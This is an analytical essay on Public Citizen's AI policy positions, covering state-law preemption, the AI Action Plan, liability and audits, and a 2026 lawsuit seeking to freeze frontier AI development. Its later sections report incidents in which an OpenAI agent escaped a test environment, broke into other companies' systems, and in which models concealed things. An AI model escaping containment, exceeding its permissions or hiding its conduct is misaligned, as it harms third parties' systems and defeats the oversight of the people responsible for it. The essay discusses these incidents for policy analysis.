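The industry had already failed to get Congress to block state AI laws. Republicans had included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in their budget bill, with support from Sacks and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. The moratorium was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. That vote is hard to reconcile with Weissman's later remark that Big Tech has "a headlock on the federal government".

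Three weeks later the administration tried a milder approach. The Action Plan recommended that agencies with discretionary AI-related funds consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make the money less effective. Agencies were to do this only as far as the law allowed, and the administration said it should not interfere with "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation.

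Public Citizen overstated this clause in its release on the plan, writing that the plan "conditions federal funding on states scrapping their consumer AI protections". The administration had proposed no such blanket condition. *Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025), from the privacy group EPIC, quotes the clause accurately and still objects to it.

But the clause was vague enough to worry states. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports told Engadget that nobody could be sure which funds counted as AI-related or which laws counted as burdensome. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology suggested that Colorado might lose money for school technology because of its law against algorithmic discrimination if the schools planned to teach about AI. He also expected "extraordinary regulatory uncertainty" for technology companies, which would hinder innovation in a way that the plan's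 supporters did not account for.

Trump went further on 11 December 2025 with an executive order that told agencies to challenge state AI laws. He argued that some were too burdensome, ideologically biased or harmful to American leadership, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the order also puts states' access to certain federal funds at risk, including broadband money. This came closer to the threat Public Citizen had described in July.

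Weissman called the order "mostly bluster" because a president "cannot unilaterally preempt state law". OpenAI had already conceded in March, in a footnote to its submission, that preemption would require an act of Congress. Weissman also claimed that there was "zero evidence" that state rules impede innovation and, without offering evidence, that they were steering it "in more positive directions". The studies of French firms and European apps give some reason to expect that state rules could impede innovation, although they do not concern these laws. But OpenAI's evidence was thin. It cited 781 state bills, most of which could be expected to fail, and its example of a harmful rule was California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024.

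In March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress preempt state laws. Weissman replied that this would "effectively mean no U.S. regulation of AI at all", apart from rules on nonconsensual intimate deepfakes, because the proposal added no significant federal standards. He exaggerated, because preempting state law would not repeal the federal consumer protection, civil rights, credit reporting and children's privacy laws, which Branch had described to the White House five months earlier as meaningful safeguards. But none of those laws requires a developer to test a powerful model before release, so Weissman was right that preemption could leave a large gap.

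The case for a single national standard is compatible with regulating AI. Microsoft argued in its submission that differing state requirements divert resources from innovation to compliance, and Amazon warned that businesses could struggle to follow them all. A model sold nationwide may have to meet the strictest state's requirements everywhere, which gives one legislature influence over people who did not elect it. OpenAI said that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. Under Trump's December order, a national standard would protect children and respect copyright, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Executive Order on establishing the National Policy Framework*.

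Public Citizen instead proposes a federal "floor" of minimum protections that states may exceed. This would protect people in states with weak laws, but companies would still face rules that differ from state to state. Only a federal ceiling, which states could not exceed, would remove those differences, and its value to the public would depend on the duties Congress put in place of the state laws.

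OpenAI's March 2025 proposal contained few such duties. Companies that chose to work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary" basis would have gained protection from state rules on the security of the most advanced models. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described the benefit in Insurance Journal (2025): "you don't have to go through the state stuff".

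## Present harms and catastrophic risk in one agenda

Weissman discusses the security of the most advanced models together with biased software, deepfakes and other damage that AI already does, though people who work on AI policy often treat them separately. In Public Citizen's response to the Biden order, he welcomed protection against "algorithmic racism" and "a focus on the potentially catastrophic uses of AI" in a single sentence.

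He has also worked on military AI, which raises both kinds of concern. He and his colleague Savannah Wooten wrote *A.I. Joe*, a February 2024 report on the subject that Branch (2025) cites in a statement to a House committee. According to *Trump Administration's Reckless AI Agenda*, an article by Beller, Branch and three other members of Public Citizen's staff, the report described a Pentagon race to deploy AI weapons that could have "deadly, irreversible consequences".

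### What Weissman lists

Weissman's lists vary with the decision he is responding to:

| Statement | Present harms he named | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023, on the Biden order | Algorithmic racism, unlabeled AI content, monopoly | "Potentially catastrophic uses" |
| July 2025, on the Action Plan | Loss of truthfulness, climate damage, appropriation of people's work, discrimination, concentrated wealth | "Catastrophic risks" |
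| November 2025, on an expected order against state laws | Emotional harm and suicide, racial disparities at work, wrongly denied health care, higher electric bills and emissions, lost jobs, loss of truth | None |
| March 2026, on the White House's legislative framework | Political deepfakes, AI companions for children, automated decisions, robotics, monitoring of workers, lost jobs, surveillance, data centers, fraud | "Out-of-control AI systems" |

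In Public Citizen's November 2025 statement, *Expected Trump AI Executive Order Does the Bidding of Big Tech*, Weissman argued that Washington should not block state laws because AI was "already causing massive harms." Existing harms suited that argument better than predicted ones. He probably omitted catastrophic risk for that reason and not because he had changed his mind, since he mentioned out-of-control systems four months later, in a March statement published by Public Citizen. He listed them last among ten problems that states were trying to address, and did not name a state law that dealt with them.

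### Who gains and who pays

In Weissman's account, the two kinds of danger are connected because companies take the gains from AI while other people bear the costs. In the July 2025 Public Citizen release, he wanted guardrails to ensure that "costs are imputed to the AI companies not their victims". In March 2026 he wrote of risks that Big Tech was "imposing on Americans (and the world)". Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. For example, an employer saves time with biased hiring software, and a rejected applicant loses the chance of a job. A developer that rushes out a dangerous model collects the revenue, while the public shares the danger.

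This account explains catastrophic risk less well, because a large enough catastrophe would harm the executives too. They might still take too much risk, since they receive a large part of the profit and would suffer only a tiny part of the total loss. But the account leaves out honest error. Even a developer that expected to pay for all the harm it caused could fail to predict how its model would behave.

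### Testing, liability and audits

Beller and colleagues want product liability, safety requirements and independent audits for AI systems in general. These remedies work well for a present harm such as a chatbot that endangers a child. In a 2025 lawsuit that Public Citizen cited to the Senate, the plaintiffs allege that an OpenAI chatbot gave a 16-year-old advice about suicide before his death. Before releasing a chatbot, a developer can simulate many conversations with distressed teenagers and withhold the product if it responds dangerously. An independent auditor can repeat the tests and check that the chatbot directs users to help.

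Liability also works here because there is an identifiable victim and a company able to pay. Florida has sued OpenAI for negligence and strict liability, among other claims, according to the National Law Review. To prove negligence, the state must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness, which helps when outsiders cannot see how a company made its decisions.

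An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) that escapes its developer's control is a harder case. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The damage was limited, but an agent that did the same to hospitals or a power grid could cause a catastrophe.

A duty to test before release would not have been enough, because the agent escaped during the company's own safety testing. The rule would also have to cover training and internal use, and require secure test environments and constant monitoring. Auditors would need to examine the developer's computer security, which takes different skills from reviewing a chatbot's advice to teenagers.

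Liability would help after a small break-in, since the affected companies could sue for their losses. It would fail after a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and its insurers may not cover the rest. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Liability is therefore a good policy for chatbots but inadequate for the gravest risks, which the government has to prevent in advance. Testing and audits can help with both if they start early enough.

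### Hype and catastrophe

In July 2025 Weissman accused the Trump administration of buying into "the AI over-hype", then ended the same statement with a warning about catastrophic risks. These remarks seem to conflict, because if companies exaggerate what AI can do, the reason to fear a catastrophe from it is less obvious.

Weissman connected them by arguing that guardrails are vital "if AI delivers on even a fraction of its technological promise". He can therefore doubt the industry's grandest predictions and, without contradiction, want protection in case some come true. Several harms on his lists could occur even if AI delivers less than that. For example, a health insurer's software can wrongly deny treatment because it works badly.

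Catastrophic risk depends much more on the size of the fraction. A model must be quite capable before it can help a novice make a biological weapon or evade its developer's control, and Weissman did not say how capable he expected AI to become. Nor did he argue, as he could have, that even a small chance of an enormous loss justifies costly precautions. His conditional therefore shows that his two remarks are consistent, but not that catastrophe was likely enough to belong on the list.

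The agent incidents of 2026 have since supplied much of the missing evidence. They show that advanced systems can already escape controls and attack outside computers without being instructed to, though they do not prove that AI will cause a catastrophe. The case for dismissing loss of control as hype is now weaker than it was in 2025.

### What the Action Plan provides

Weissman's July statement also gives no credit to the parts of the Action Plan that deal with severe risks. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the administration acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behavior hard to predict. It recommends:

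- **Model evaluation:** the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, would test the most advanced models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.
- **Biosecurity:** research institutions that receive federal funds would have to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. The government would also set up a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers.
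- **Reliability:** the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, would lead a program on understanding models' inner workings, controlling them and making them resist attack.
- **Incident response:** the government would add AI failures to its plans for responding to cyberattacks and train response teams to handle them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, judged the AI Action Plan more favorably than Weissman did. MacKenzie, in *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, listed biosecurity, incident response, research on control and model evaluation among the group's proposals that the administration had adopted. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), Ivan Lopez thought the evaluation proposals pointed "in the right direction", but Stephanie Pell doubted that federal agencies could carry out the security work after the administration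 had cut and demoralized their staff.

The biosecurity proposal comes closest to what Weissman wants. Biden had already told agencies to make screening a condition of research funding, and the Trump administration called for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", a phrase Hopkins also highlights in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. But the condition would bind scientists who buy DNA, not companies that build AI models. CAISI would test models "in partnership with" their developers, and the administration did not propose requiring companies to submit models or to delay release if the results were bad.

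Weissman could therefore have praised the research and biosecurity measures and still objected that the plan left AI developers free to refuse tests. By mentioning only the danger, he gave the impression that the administration had ignored it. The administration did much less about the present harms on his lists. Aaron Klein and Jude Poirier, also writing for Brookings, found that it neglected the discrimination built into AI training data, including data used in mortgage lending.

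### The 2026 incidents and the lawsuit

Branch, not Weissman, gave Public Citizen's first response to the July incident. After news that the agent had also compromised a second company's environment, Branch said Congress should publicly question Altman and stop relying on voluntary action. He wanted the government to have emergency powers so that private companies would not be the only ones to decide "when — or whether — to pause, contain, or disable" a dangerous model. The group also asked Congress to consider mandatory incident reports, independent safety evaluations, cybersecurity standards, and oversight of exceptionally capable models before deployment.

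OpenAI later disclosed six more incidents, including some in which models concealed things. The title of Public Citizen's response, *Big Tech's Recklessness Warrants Civil and Criminal Investigation*, shows that the group's position had hardened. On 16 September 2026 the group joined 19 other organizations in a letter to the Senate, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI, 2026). The signatories wrote that the most advanced systems posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They asked for binding federal safety standards and mandatory independent audits, and for states to keep the right to go further.

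Public Citizen and three other nonprofits then sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November, as Public Citizen announced in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026). The other plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They argue that the companies broke California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's use of their property, such as computer systems. The companies did not immediately comment.

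In an email to Public Citizen's supporters that Sommer (2026) reposted, Weissman condemned the executives' "unhinged risk-taking at the public's expense" and said the suit asked the court to "apply existing law" and "freeze further AI development". That request goes further than the moratorium he proposed in 2023, which covered only deployment and would have come from Congress.

The rest of the email, written in the group's voice, calls for a pause on the most dangerous systems "until enforceable safety standards are in place". Like the moratorium Weissman proposed in 2023, this pause might never end, because a judge cannot make Congress write those standards. It would also leave companies outside the suit, including Chinese ones, free to continue. The case for a pause is strongest if no lesser safety measure would work, and the plaintiffs do claim that the companies have no reliable way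 to control their systems.

The suit also changes how Public Citizen treats the industry's predictions. Sixteen months after Weissman complained of hype, Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs quote the executives' warnings at length and add, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." In one of these warnings, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Such statements are useful evidence that the companies knew of a danger, but weaker evidence of its size. An executive may exaggerate a product's power to impress investors, and a company preparing to sell shares has a legal incentive to disclose every risk it can think of. The supporter email handles this better because it sets aside the executives' "most grandiose claims" and relies on what AI agents have already done.

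### Objections to a single agenda

The most common objection to addressing present harms and catastrophic risk together is that talk of catastrophe diverts attention from people whom AI harms now. Legislators have limited time, and a company may prefer a debate about future superintelligence to one about its current products. The Action Plan lends this objection some support, because the administration planned to study catastrophic risks while telling NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance.

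Public Citizen's work in 2026 also supports it. In the September letter, the signatories listed additional chatbot protections for children among "other important measures", not in the minimum they asked of the Senate. In the November suit, the plaintiffs say that the threat from advanced models forced them to divert resources from other planned work. They have a legal reason to say so, since California generally lets private parties sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. But if the claim is true, the two causes compete for resources.

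Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, offers a good reply in the group's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Greer distrusts the industry's leaders but believes them about the danger, and wants rules that hold companies accountable for "the harm they've already done, while also preventing future harm". A law that forced companies to open their models to independent testers would serve both aims. Weissman's November 2025 statement also shows that he can campaign on present harms without mentioning catastrophe.

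People who worry most about catastrophe have the opposite complaint, that a long list hides the gravest risk. In July 2025 Weissman put catastrophic risks last of seven items and did not explain what they were. Beller and colleagues listed fifteen legislative goals that month. None specifically addressed biological weapons or loss of control over a model, and the closest was human control of autonomous weapons. The order of items in a press statement need not reflect their priority, and a broad list can attract allies who would not campaign on catastrophe alone. Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies signed the September letter alongside groups devoted to AI safety. Still, Weissman's lists did not tell a legislator with time for only one bill which danger to address first.

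The two dangers may also need different regulators. An official who investigates deceptive advertising is unlikely to know how to test whether a model can help make a pathogen. State attorneys general have nevertheless pursued both. In June 2026, several states subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of chatbot users (Fortune, 2026). In August, a group of states demanded the company's records on unauthorized intrusions by its models and on the safety of its tests, in a letter published by the Pennsylvania Attorney General (2026).

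Those investigations began after something had gone wrong, but catastrophic risk calls for specialists who can examine a model beforehand. Weissman's agenda does not require one agency to do everything. Public Citizen's staff compare AI with cars, food and medicine, and in the United States one agency sets safety standards for cars while another approves drugs. Congress could likewise leave chatbots and hiring software to consumer protection and civil rights agencies, and give CAISI the power to demand access to the most advanced models.
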